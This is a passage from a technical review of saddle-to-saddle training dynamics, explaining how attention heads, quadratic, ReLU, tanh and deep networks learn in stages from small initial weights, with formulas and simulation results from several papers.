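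In the quadratic case, the data still determine the direction in which the fastest unit grows. By the formula that relates the components of a unit, when the leading component has grown from ε to order one, component k has reached only about ε^(1−sₖ/sₘ). This is the same exponent as in linear networks, but here it applies to the components of a single unit. If the leading eigenvalues are equal, the data do not favour any of their directions, and the unit's random initialization determines the direction instead.

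### Attention heads as units

Self-attention without the softmax is quadratic in this sense. The value weights are the outgoing weights, and the rest of the head's output is quadratic in the queries and keys together. The matrix Z(x) is then a cubic function of the input.

In an earlier paper with Aaditya Singh, *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025), the same three researchers found staircase-shaped loss curves in this model. They trained the model to do linear regression on data inside its input. Each training example is a sequence of pairs (xₙ, yₙ) with yₙ = w·xₙ, followed by a query x_q whose answer the network must predict. The vector w is different in every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the pairs, an ability known as in-context learning.

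If each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and certain other weights start at zero (where they remain), a head contributes

v (k·β)(q·x_q), where β is the average of yₙxₙ over the sequence.

Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. While the weights are small,

dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q, dk/dt = vΛ²q and dq/dt = vΛ²k.

Each eigenvalue λ of Λ gives the combined matrix for k and q one positive and one negative eigenvalue, ±λ²/2, so the sign assumption in the 2026 proposition holds automatically.

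In the main experiment, the inputs had four dimensions, with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along the eigenvectors of Λ. The model had four heads and saw 31 pairs per sequence. The loss dropped four times in each of six runs with different random starts. During each drop, the key and query vectors of one head grew and turned towards the eigenvector with the next largest variance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues derived a formula for the loss on each plateau. With these settings, it gives 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and then 0.14 at the end of training. The simulated plateaus matched the formula well.

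The fixed points of this model compute 16 different functions, one for each subset of the four eigenvectors, and training passed near fixed points for only five of them. On the plateau after m drops, the network performs principal component regression, which uses only the m directions in which the inputs vary most. For long sequences, each drop lowers the loss by the variance of the newly learned direction.

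The theory reduces the growth of each head to one equation:

τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³(1 + (1 + tr Λ/λ)/N) v⁵.

Here τ is a time constant, N is the number of pairs and tr Λ is the sum of the variances. The v² term is the one from the simple example, and the v⁵ term stops the growth when the head has learned its direction. The equation assumes that at each stage one head grows with k, q and v of equal length while the others do not change. This assumption is a guess drawn partly from simulations. The equation's numerical solution agreed closely with the simulated value weights, but the paper does not prove that random starting weights produce the assumed pattern.

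#### Merged keys and queries

Theoretical papers often merge a head's key and query matrices into a single matrix U, so that the head contributes v βᵀUx_q. With at least as many heads as input dimensions, the merged and unmerged models can compute the same functions, but the merged model's loss has a single plateau and a single drop.

The merged head is linear in U. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that the model is exactly a linear network with one output, whose inputs are products of the entries of β and x_q. Such a network has no intermediate saddle, and its loss drops only once, after a time proportional to ln(1/ε). Whether the steps appear therefore depends on the parameterization, even when the data and the set of possible functions are the same.

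#### Heads with several key and query vectors

Heads in practical transformers have several key and query vectors. In this model, all the key and query vectors in a head share a single value weight v. With eight input dimensions and nine heads, the loss had eight clear plateaus when each head had one key-query pair, four when each had two, and two when each had four.

A long plateau occurs when a new head has to grow from nearly zero. Once its value weight v is large, the equations for the head's remaining pairs become linear, and those pairs grow exponentially at a rate proportional to v. This growth takes time of order ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, so the network learns the next directions after a short pause or none. The network can therefore learn several directions during one drop in the loss while adding only one unit.

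#### What the first account left open

For a given starting size, the time a head needs to learn a direction with variance λ is proportional to 1/λ². The direction with variance 0.1 therefore takes 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4. This explains the order of the steps and why later plateaus are longer. Unequal variances cannot be the only cause of the steps, though, because the plateaus remain when all the variances are equal. Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this, along with the effect of adding heads, among the facts that the earlier paper had not explained.

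Attention heads with random starting weights differ in size, so they start growing quickly at different times, even if the data treat all directions alike. In a layer with more heads, the largest starting values are closer together, so the plateaus are shorter. Zhang and colleagues used only ten units for quadratic networks and attention, compared with 50 for linear and ReLU networks, because larger layers make the plateaus very short.

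#### Softmax and other optimizers

Adding softmax to the same experiments did not change the basic pattern. The loss dropped once when keys and queries were merged, and several times, with slower phases in between, when they were separate.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports a similar end state for multi-head softmax attention. Some trained heads have a positive effect, some have a negative effect, and "dummy" heads have nearly zero weights, like silent units. This supports the idea that attention can leave heads unused, but it is weaker evidence that attention learns heads one at a time, because the characteristic weight patterns appeared early in training and then persisted.

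Whether heads learn one after another also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the theory of linear attention to Muon, an optimizer that gives every direction of a weight matrix an update of similar size. In the continuous-time version of Muon, all heads learn at the same time. A plausible reason is that being ahead no longer makes a head grow faster. The calculation uses simplified weights, which changes the training dynamics under Muon, but simulations with the original weights showed the same effect.

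### Quadratic networks with fixed outgoing weights

A quadratic activation alone does not make one hidden unit learn before the others. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a student network whose output is the average of (wₖ·x)²/N over its p hidden units, where N is the input dimension. The teacher network has the same form, with p* hidden units whose weight vectors are perpendicular. Training changes only the incoming weights, and it uses each example once, as in Saad and Solla's model.

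The analysis uses the same kind of order parameters. The overlap between student unit k and teacher unit l is ρₖₗ, and the overlap between student units k and k′ is Qₖₖ′, both divided by N. Each student unit starts at the teacher's length (Qₖₖ = 1), while its overlaps with the teacher are small random numbers of size ε, about 1/√N in a simulation. For six student units, three teacher units and 10,000 inputs, the average of ten simulations followed the theoretical curves closely.

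At a small learning rate, the student first adjusts the lengths of its weight vectors. All Qₖₖ approach p/(p+2), which lowers the loss a little although no unit has aligned with the teacher. A plateau follows, on which

dρₖₗ/dt = (8/(pp*)) ρₖₗ.

The overlaps grow exponentially and independently of one another. Because the outgoing weight is fixed, the growth rate is the same for every unit, so the ratios between the overlaps do not change. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, the growth rate of u depends on v, which is itself growing.

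The rate falls with the student's width p because the output is an average over units. But Bocchi and colleagues found numerically that the learning rate with the fastest escape grows in proportion to p, which cancels this effect. With that choice, the average relative reduction of the loss during the plateau is

4ε²(exp(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p+2)).

The time constant is p*/16 and depends only on the teacher. The student's width appears only in the denominator. For three teacher units and ε = 0.01, extrapolating the formula to the point where the loss has halved gives a time of about 1.35 for three student units and 1.26 for infinitely many. A wider student is more likely to have a unit that starts with a large overlap, but under exponential growth the escape time depends only logarithmically on the starting overlap. When growth follows dv/dt = v², the escape time is inversely proportional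 to the starting size, so a larger start shortens it much more.

The curvature of the loss on the plateau also depends little on width. The plateau is at a saddle point, which has only about three downhill directions for every 10,000 flat ones in a network with six student units, three teacher units and 10,000 inputs.

Since the outgoing weights are equal, any rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves the output unchanged, as in linear networks. The solutions with zero error therefore form a continuous set, and after the plateau, gradient flow ends at the one closest to the starting weights. The student's units do not match the teacher's one by one in this solution, which generally spreads the target over all student units instead of leaving some inactive.

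The plateau does not fit the account based on effective width. The student's weight vectors there are perpendicular to each other and equally long, so no network with fewer than p units could compute the same function, even when the teacher has fewer units than the student. The point would remain a fixed point if the outgoing weights could also learn, because their gradients are zero there too. It is thus a case that Şimşek and colleagues left open, a fixed point of a network with more units than necessary that does not come from a narrower one. The units start at ordinary size here, far from any state of reduced effective width, so the fifth premise of the argument does not hold. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop therefore does not by itself show that a network has been behaving like a narrower one.

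## ReLU and tanh networks: where the prediction holds and where it fails

ReLU and tanh units are neither linear nor quadratic in their weights, so the analyses in the last two sections do not cover them directly. But while the weights are tiny, both kinds of network behave much like a linear one, in which the units turn towards a common direction and grow together. In ReLU networks this leads to states that gradient flow preserves, and the loss can fall in steps, but in tanh networks it generally does not lead to such states.

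### Early alignment in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit contributes v · max(0, u·x) to the output. While all weights are small, the output is negligible next to the target y, and gradient flow on the squared loss gives

dv/dt = u·D and du/dt = vD, where D = ⟨y x · 1[u·x > 0]⟩.

The factor 1[u·x > 0] is 1 when the unit is active on x and 0 otherwise. D corresponds to the input-output correlation matrix in a linear network, except that each unit has its own D, which depends on the examples that activate it.

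Suppose |u| and |v| start equal, in which case gradient flow keeps them equal. A unit with positive v then turns towards D, and a unit with negative v turns away from it. The time this takes does not depend on the starting size ε, but the time the unit needs to become large is proportional to ln(1/ε). For small ε, the unit's direction therefore settles long before the loss changes.

The possible final directions are the peaks and valleys of one function, G(u) = ⟨y max(0, u·x)⟩, over all vectors u of length one. Units with positive v move toward a peak, and units with negative v move toward a valley. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) called this effect quantizing, and later work calls it early alignment. According to *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), the units cover all directions at the start, but most or all of them end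 this phase close to one of a few directions. In an example in *Compressive Sensing* (2026), only three directions remain after 3,000 steps of gradient descent.

The smallest case has two training points, x₁ = (1, 0.5) with target 1 and x₂ = (−1, 2) with target −1. The inputs are perpendicular. A unit with positive v that is active on x₁ turns towards x₁. If it is also active on x₂, the second point pushes it away until it is inactive there. Similarly, a unit with negative v that is active on x₂ turns towards x₂. The remaining units, about half, end up inactive on both points and stop moving.

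With the loss ½⟨(f − y)²⟩, the group pointing along x₂ grows at rate |x₂|/2 ≈ 1.12, and the group along x₁ at |x₁|/2 ≈ 0.56. If the weights start at one millionth, the groups become large at about t = 12 and t = 25. The loss falls from ½ to ¼ and then to zero. Zhang and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units on these two points. The incoming weights lay along a single ray on the middle plateau and along two at the end.

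ReLU units on the same ray are proportional, so they act as one effective unit. On the middle plateau, the network has learned the function −max(0, x₂·x)/5. This function is flat on one side of a line through the origin and sloped on the other, so it has one kink. The second group adds max(0, x₁·x)/1.25 and a second kink. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe ReLU networks as learning functions with more and more kinks.

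*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports the same sequence for 50 units on another two-dimensional dataset. Each unit either joined one of two aligned groups or became inactive, and the loss then dropped sharply twice.

Alignment can also hinder training. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which the early directions are misleading and a perfect fit would need units pointing in all directions. Because the units have already gathered around a few directions, gradient descent can have difficulty reaching the best solution.

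### Proofs for perpendicular inputs

Theorists have followed the training of ReLU networks through every saddle when all training inputs are perpendicular to each other, as in the two-point example. A unit that grows along one input then does not affect the output on any other, which makes the mathematics much simpler. But requiring perpendicular inputs limits the result to datasets with no more examples than input dimensions.

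Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that for such data, gradient flow from small weights moves between saddles and reaches zero loss with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The proof requires one unit with positive v that is active on every example with a positive target, and one with negative v that is active on every example with a negative target. The loss then drops only twice, once for each unit.

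That condition is hard to meet. With 64 examples, half of them positive, a random unit meets it for the positive half with probability 2⁻³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. The width must therefore grow exponentially with the number of examples n.

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, removed this requirement. They assume perpendicular inputs of length one, and units whose incoming and outgoing weights start at the same size ε, with random directions and signs. They also assume that once a unit becomes inactive on an example, it stays inactive on that example. This matches standard software, which sets ReLU's slope at zero to zero.

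A unit can use an example if the unit is active on that example at the start and its outgoing weight has the same sign as the target. A random unit can use a given example with probability 1/4, so the chance that none of m units can use it is (3/4)ᵐ. A width of order ln n is therefore enough to cover all n examples. The theorem also requires that no two units can use exactly the same set of examples, which is very likely unless the width is exponentially large.

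As ε goes to zero, a simple procedure determines the whole course of training. In this procedure, time is in units of ln(1/ε) and unit j has size ε^pⱼ. The exponent pⱼ starts at 1, and the unit becomes large when pⱼ reaches 0.

1. For each small unit, take the examples that it can use and that the network has not yet fitted. The unit aligns with the sum of these inputs, weighted by the absolute values of their targets, and its exponent falls at the rate (1/n)√(Σy²), with the sum over the same examples.
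2. The first unit whose exponent reaches zero immediately grows to the size at which it fits all these examples exactly. It does not change again.
3. Remove the fitted examples from the sets of the other units, which keep their current exponents, and return to step 1.

Suppose there are four examples, all with target 1. Unit A can use the first three, and unit B can use the last two. Exponent A falls at the rate √3/4 and reaches zero at t = 2.31. By then exponent B has fallen to 0.18. Only the fourth example is left for B, so exponent B then falls at the slower rate 1/4 and reaches zero at t = 3.04. If B had started growing only after the first drop, it would not have become large until t = 6.31. The length of a plateau therefore depends on growth during earlier plateaus as well as on the current saddle.

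Town and colleagues prove that the weights converge to this process as ε goes to zero, except at the moments when it jumps. They call this the first rigorous proof of incremental learning for ReLU networks. In an experiment with six units and 64 examples in 64 dimensions, the loss dropped at the times the procedure had computed in advance, and each drop coincided with the network fitting another set of examples.

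At each drop, the new unit fits roughly half of the remaining examples with its sign, so about log₂ n drops are enough to fit nearly all of them. The solution uses more units than the ideal one, which has a single unit per sign. If all targets are ±1 and each unit fits exactly half of what is left, the sum of squared weights is only about 2.4 times the smallest possible. Town and colleagues prove that it stays within a constant factor of this minimum when the targets are bounded. An earlier proof showed that networks of less than exponential width usually do not reach the minimum.

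For other data there are only partial results. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study networks with activations such as ReLU and its powers. They prove that if training starts close enough to a saddle where some units are silent, it stays near it for a long time, while the small weights remain small and settle into fixed directions. In their experiments, gradient descent then left the saddle and approached another one with silent units, but they could not prove this.

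### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle of plateaus and drops as an algorithm for any two-layer network whose units output zero when their incoming weights are zero. The algorithm divides the units into active ones and "dormant" ones, whose weights are still tiny. All units start dormant.

The first step lets the dormant units align. Let r(x) be the target minus the output of the active units. The utility of a dormant unit with weights θ is

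U(θ) = ⟨v φ(x; u) · r(x)⟩,

the correlation between the unit's contribution and what the network still gets wrong. For a ReLU unit at the start of training, it equals v·G(u). Dormant units barely affect r, so each one moves independently towards a direction that increases its utility.

The second step determines which unit becomes active. Writing θ̄ for the direction of θ, the size of a unit obeys

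d|θ|/dt = κ|θ|^(κ−1) U(θ̄),

where κ is 2 for linear and ReLU units, and 3 for quadratic units and attention heads without softmax. The unit reaches size one when the integral of κU(θ̄) over time equals ln(1/|θ₀|) for κ = 2, or 1/|θ₀| − 1 for κ = 3, where |θ₀| is its starting size. The first unit to do so becomes active, and the others keep the sizes and directions they have reached.

In the third step, only the active units train, until the loss stops falling. An active unit can return to zero and become dormant again. The algorithm then recalculates r and repeats the cycle until no dormant units remain or the weights are at a local minimum.

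Kunin and colleagues tested the algorithm on four models.

| Model | What the network learns at each drop | Status of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear network | the coefficient of one more input | proved to match gradient flow for vanishing ε |
| Fully connected linear network | one more direction | conjecture that matches simulations well |
| Linear attention | the input direction with the next largest variance | formula for the loss levels, lower bounds for the times |
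| Quadratic network on modular addition | one more frequency | formula for the loss levels, lower bounds for the times |

For diagonal networks, the proof shows that the algorithm produces the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's. In the other models, Kunin and colleagues rely on simulations to connect the algorithm to actual training. The predicted times for attention and quadratic networks are lower bounds because the formulas assume that units align instantly. When κ is 3, a unit's turning rate and relative growth rate are both proportional to its size, so small units turn slowly as well as grow slowly.

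In a fully connected linear network, a single direction can be spread over all the units, so Kunin and colleagues apply the algorithm to directions instead of units. They conjecture that after the loss has dropped k times, the network has learned the k leading eigenvectors of C⟨xxᵀ⟩⁻¹Cᵀ, and the loss is half the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues left open which of many fixed points the network approaches at each stage, and this conjecture is a possible answer. In simulations with Gaussian inputs of unequal variance, it predicted the growth of the singular values well.

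The modular addition result was new. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b and keep the remainder after division by p. The network receives two copies of a fixed list of p numbers, the template, one shifted cyclically by a and the other by b, and has to output the template shifted by a + b. The template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the size of each wave's Fourier coefficient measures its strength. Kunin and colleagues prove that dormant quadratic units maximize their utility when their weights form cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency. Once the network has learned that frequency, the remaining units solve the same problem with it removed, so the network learns frequencies in order of strength.

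In Kunin and colleagues' simulation, p was 20 and the template had three frequencies with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero. The utility grows with the cube of the coefficient, so for a given starting size, halving the coefficient multiplies the lower bound on the waiting time by eight. The 18 hidden units ended up in three groups, one for each frequency. To derive the loss levels, Kunin and colleagues assumed that a whole group becomes active at once, and showed that six or more units can fit a frequency as well as possible. Each drop in loss therefore adds one frequency but several units.

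Whether training follows the algorithm in general is an open question. Kunin and colleagues also point out that the algorithm covers only two-layer networks and that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps.

### Why tanh units do not act as one

The second step of the algorithm assumes that one unit outgrows the others. In networks with κ = 2, units that point in the same direction grow in proportion, so many become large together. This is harmless for linear and ReLU units because a group of proportional units is equivalent to a single unit. That equivalence does not hold for tanh units, which also have κ = 2.

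Zhang and colleagues trained 50 tanh units with starting weights of about one millionth on the target tanh(x₁) + tanh(2x₂), with independent Gaussian inputs. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z, so the network initially behaves like a linear network with a single output. The average ⟨y x⟩ is about (0.61, 0.73), so all units align with a direction about 50 degrees from the x₁ axis, between the two directions in the target. As predicted, the incoming weights in the simulation had approximately rank one just after the first drop in the loss.

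Take two units along this direction r, one with all its weights twice as large as the other's. If z = r·x, they contribute

2 tanh(2z) + tanh(z).

With linear units, the corresponding sum would be 4z + z = 5z, which one unit can produce. No single tanh unit can produce the tanh sum, so the effective width is two. Similarly, 50 tanh units of different sizes generally have effective width 50, even if they all point in the same direction.

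Gradient flow does not preserve the ratio between the units either. The gradient for a tanh unit's incoming weights contains the factor 1/cosh²(u·x), which shrinks when u·x is large. For an input with z = 1, this factor is 0.07 for the larger unit and 0.42 for the smaller one. If only the outgoing weights mattered, the smaller unit's incoming weights would change half as fast as the larger unit's. With this factor included, they change about three times as fast on this input.

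So when the weights become large, the network is not close to an invariant manifold of effective width one, and nothing guides it to the saddle where one unit fits the target as well as it can. Zhang and colleagues say their theory cannot predict training in this case after the loss first drops.

A tanh network can still group its units. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes a network of 1,000 tanh units trained on the target tanh(x). At the end of training the units pointed in two opposite directions, and they grouped more tightly when the starting weights were smaller. Opposite tanh units can compute the same function, so this is as expected if the network had found the single unit in the target. Because that target needs only one unit, the experiment does not show whether a tanh network would add a second one in a separate stage.

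Plateaus with effective width one can also occur with S-shaped activations. In Saad and Solla's model, for example, the early dynamics make the units equal in length as well as direction.

### The lowest-order term decides the early behaviour

The tanh case is an example of a more general rule that Zhang and colleagues propose. Expand φ(x; u) in powers of u around zero. For a hidden neuron this gives

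σ(u·x) = σ(0) + σ′(0)(u·x) + ½σ″(0)(u·x)² + …

When the weights are small, the first nonzero term is much larger than the rest and determines how the units start to grow. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks (2023)* had already classified activations in a similar way, assigning a "multiplicity" of one to tanh and two to z·tanh(z).

For training to then continue from saddle to saddle, early growth must also produce a pattern that gradient flow preserves and that has a smaller effective width.

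| Activation | First nonzero term | Pattern after early growth | Does the pattern act as one unit? | Simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z), sin(z) | linear | many units along one direction | no | rank-one weights at first, then outside the theory |
| z·tanh(z) | quadratic | one large unit, the rest tiny | yes | saddle to saddle |
| z³ | cubic | one large unit, the rest tiny | yes | saddle to saddle |

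The function z·tanh(z) is a useful comparison because it also contains tanh, and scaling u does not simply scale its output. The prediction holds for it because its Taylor series starts with z², so one unit outgrows the others and leaves them close to zero, as in a quadratic network. With ten units, starting weights of 0.005 and a target made of two such units, one unit was large on the middle plateau and two were large at the end. Tanh units, by contrast, do not leave most of the others close to zero as they grow.

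The rule requires that the first term of the activation's Taylor series correlates with the target. Consider SiLU, the function z/(1 + e^(−z)), whose series begins z/2 + z²/4. If the target is x₁² + x₂² and the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, the average ⟨y x⟩ is zero, so the linear term has no effect at first. The quadratic term dominates instead, and the units should separate as quadratic units do. With a target such as x₁, the units would align as in a linear network.

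The expansion of a sigmoid unit around zero starts with a constant, σ(0) = ½, so the all-zero state is generally not a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues simulated a sigmoid network of 50 units, with starting weights of one millionth and the target σ(x₁) + σ(2x₂), whose average is one. At zero, the gradient for every outgoing weight is −½, so there is no initial plateau. The outgoing weights all grow together until each is about 0.04 and the output is approximately one for every input.

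After that, every unit's incoming weights receive almost the same push, v⟨(y − 1)x⟩/4. By this calculation the units remain equal to within about a millionth, so the network stays close to an invariant manifold of effective width one. If the best fit that equal units can reach is a saddle, the network can leave it only after the differences between units have grown, as in Saad and Solla's model.

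## Deep networks and transformers

The growth analyses for linear, quadratic and ReLU units cover networks with one hidden layer, but most networks in use have many. The embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds also exist in deep networks, since each layer is still a sum over units.

The account of growth is harder to extend to deep networks. With one hidden layer, each unit's input is the training data, which never changes, so the equations for tiny weights have fixed coefficients, such as the input-output correlation matrix. In a deep network, a unit receives its input from earlier layers and its error through later layers, and all of these layers are still learning. Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper networks.

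### Why depth slows the escape from zero

Consider a chain of L layers with one weight each, f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L x, where every weight starts at ε. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so while the output is small, all weights follow

dw/dt = Γw^(L−1),

where Γ is the strength of the correlation between input and target. With two layers the growth is exponential. With more layers the weights grow extremely slowly at first, and the time they need to reach one is (ε^(−(L−2)) − 1)/((L−2)Γ). For Γ = 1 this gives:

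| Layers | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 6 | 25 million | 250 billion |

With three or more layers, the loss is flat to second order around zero, so the saddle there has no downward curvature to move the weights away.

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Divit Rawal and Michael DeWeese prove a similar law for deep networks with a single output and smooth activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ for r = 1, to ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and to ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of three or more. Γ is the length of the vector ⟨yx⟩, the average of target times input. The number of small layers determines how the time depends on ε, while total depth and width change only the constant factor.

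The proof builds on a conservation law for linear and ReLU networks: gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers constant, so layers that start small grow together. With smooth activations, this difference changes by an amount that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a hidden unit's input. For tanh this expression is about −(2/3)z³, which is negligible while the signals are weak. The small layers therefore still grow together, and training reduces to the growth of one signal passing through the network.

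Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they determined the unknown constant at one starting scale and used it to predict the escape times at the others. Simulations agreed closely with these predictions. The predictions also held for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including targets built from the class labels. When the target combined several features, their contributions to Γ added as vectors and could partly cancel, which lengthened the plateau. Escape times predicted from Γ had an average error of 0.8%, compared with 49% for those predicted from the sum of the separate feature strengths.

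All these features emerge together during the first escape, because a network with one output has a single vector ⟨yx⟩ to follow. The theory therefore gives the length of the first plateau but no later steps, which the paper leaves open. The theory also requires Γ > 0. A chain with one unit per layer has the same delay, so this plateau does not require interchangeable units.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

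Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, asked which function a deep ReLU network without biases starts to learn when its weights start close to zero. Near zero, the loss is approximately a constant plus a term that is linear in the outputs. Multiplying all the weights by a positive factor λ multiplies this term by λ^L, where L is the number of layers, so the path of the weight vector's direction does not depend on the starting scale. If the weights start small enough, they settle into a direction while they are still tiny and then grow along it. Each of these "escape directions" has its own speed, and the fastest one lowers the linear term most for a given sum of squared weights.

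The main theorem is that, along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) times the first. ReLU also has little effect in these layers, because almost all of its inputs are positive.

The total size of the weights explains why the rank is low. If the squared weights of a layer add up to one, a rank-one matrix can pass on a signal at full strength, but a matrix with two equal singular values passes it on at 71%. Ten layers with two equal singular values would reduce the signal to 1/32 of its original strength. The fastest direction can therefore have only a few layers that are far from rank one.

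The guarantee is weak at realistic depths. The theorem shows that the largest singular value of layer ℓ accounts for all but at most 8c/(√ℓ − c) of the sum of the layer's squared singular values, where c depends on the data and the escape speed. This bound is informative only if ℓ > 81c². For the eight-point dataset described next, c is about 38, so if deeper networks escaped at the same speed, the bound would become informative only at about layer 115,000.

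Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small initial weights, and the loss showed two distinct plateaus. After the first plateau, every layer's weight matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four.

At the first escape, the early layers can have higher rank, unlike in deep linear networks, where every layer has rank one. Bantzis and colleagues studied a three-layer network on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. If all the layers have rank one, the escape speed is at most √2 − 1, about 0.41. A solution with four units in the first layer and one in the second reaches 0.5, and its first weight matrix has rank two. Gradient descent on the simplified loss often found this faster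 solution, and wider networks found it more often. One escape can therefore add several units to one layer and only one to the next.

Bantzis and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by its "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of dimensions through which a network can pass its signal at some intermediate point and still compute the function. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks learn functions of increasing bottleneck rank, one plateau at a time. To prove this, they would need to show that gradient descent leaves each saddle in the fastest direction and that the layers stay close to rank one until the next saddle. Finding the fastest direction can be computationally intractable even in shallow networks.

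### Neuron Pursuit

Kumar and Haupt analysed deep networks in terms of individual neurons. They showed that near saddles with silent neurons, the small weights settle into fixed directions. This result holds for networks of any depth whose activation is ReLU, leaky ReLU or a power of these.

In directions that correlate positively with the remaining error, the squared length of each hidden neuron's incoming weights is p times that of its outgoing weights, where p is the power in the activation (one for ReLU). A neuron whose incoming weights are zero therefore has zero outgoing weights too, and is silent in the sense used for the embedded fixed points. In the paper's simulations, many neurons became silent while the network's weights were still near zero.

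Kumar and Haupt turned these findings into a training algorithm called Neuron Pursuit. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer and trains this narrow network by gradient descent from specially chosen weights. It then repeatedly adds a neuron, choosing its layer and its incoming and outgoing weights, and trains the enlarged network. The algorithm is designed to follow the route that the theory proposes for ordinary training, from the solution of a narrow network to that of a slightly wider one.

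Their experiments showed that the algorithm can learn, which is evidence that a sequence of ever wider networks can lead to a good solution. Because the algorithm adds neurons by design, the experiments are not evidence that gradient descent on a wide network follows such a sequence. Kumar and Haupt describe a proof for all of ordinary training in deep networks as an open problem.

### Which kind of separation a layer shows

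Zhang and colleagues trained six deeper networks from small weights on small synthetic tasks. In all six, the loss plateaued between two drops. The table describes the weights of the first layer.

| Network | Units per layer | Just after the first drop | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer linear | 50 | rank one | rank two |
| Linear convolutional layer, then a linear layer | 50 | rank one | rank two |
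| Three-layer ReLU | 50 | one ray | two rays |
| ReLU convolutional layer, then a ReLU layer | 50 | one ray | two rays |
| Linear attention, then two linear layers | 10 | one large head | two large heads |
| Quadratic layer, then a linear layer | 10 | one large unit | two large units |

The fifth network is a one-layer linear transformer. Its attention heads grew one at a time, as they do without the additional layers.

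From these results, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that one can predict a layer's behaviour from how its units depend on their own incoming weights. If the dependence is linear, some directions should grow before others across all the units, and if it is quadratic, some units should grow before others. A three-layer linear network and a linear attention layer both multiply three small weight matrices. They behave differently because each attention head has its own keys, queries and values, whereas all the units in a linear layer share the weights of the other layers.

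Suppose a unit with weights u and v is in series with a shared weight w. While the output is small, du/dt = Γwv and dv/dt = Γwu. Because all units share w, it speeds them up equally, so no unit gains on the others by being larger.

The conjecture also covers the effects of the data, and deep linear networks may not fit that part of it. In a linear network with one hidden layer, directions with equal singular values grow together. With three layers of weights that start aligned with the data, the weights for a direction with singular value one follow dw/dt = w²(1 − w³). If the weights for two such directions start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only about 0.09 when the first reaches 0.9. Unequal starting weights can therefore separate directions in deep linear networks, much as they separate units in quadratic ones.

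Depth also raises the question of which layers become wider at each step. With one output, the last hidden layer would need an effective width of only one, so the first drop could widen both layers but the second could widen only the first layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two outputs in three of the six networks. They leave the one-output case, and the general question for transformers, to future research.

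### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that a signal can bypass the layer. Zhang and colleagues compared three four-layer linear networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 units per hidden layer:

- no skip: W₄W₃W₂W₁x
- one layer skipped: W₄W₃(W₂W₁x + W₁x)
- two layers skipped: W₄(W₃W₂W₁x + W₁x)

All three networks learned in stages, and those that skipped more layers learned faster. The skipped layers can stay near zero while the others learn, so the four-layer network behaves like one with three or two layers. If all weights have size ε and the second layer is skipped, the gradients of W₁, W₃ and W₄ are of order ε², but the gradient of W₂ is of order ε³. The chain calculation suggests that at ε = 0.01 the escape would take about 5,000 time units through four layers, 99 through three and 4.6 through two. ReLU networks behaved similarly.

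In *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2018), Emin Orhan and Xaq Pitkow argued that deep networks learn slowly partly because of degenerate states in which units are identical, inactive or linearly dependent, and that skip connections remove these states, in part by breaking the permutation symmetry of the units. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, skip connections shortened the plateaus but did not remove them. The state with all weights at zero remains a fixed point in these networks because no skip connection bypasses the first and last layers.

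The permutation symmetry also remains in a reduced form. In the network that skips one layer, each unit in the second hidden layer receives a direct copy of the corresponding unit in the first. The two layers therefore cannot be relabelled independently, and exchanging two units preserves the network's output only if the same pair is exchanged in both layers.

In a transformer, each skip connection bypasses a whole attention or feed-forward layer. The layer's heads or neurons add their results to the bypassing signal, so swapping two heads or two neurons within a layer, along with their weights, still doesn't change the network's output. The permutation-symmetry part of Orhan and Pitkow's argument therefore does not apply to these units.

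Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks with skip connections may also become more complex by using more layers. They cite research in which large transformers kept their performance after up to half of their deeper layers were removed and the networks were trained a little further. Because that research examined networks that were already trained, it does not show that the layers started to contribute one after another.

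### Transformers trained on real data

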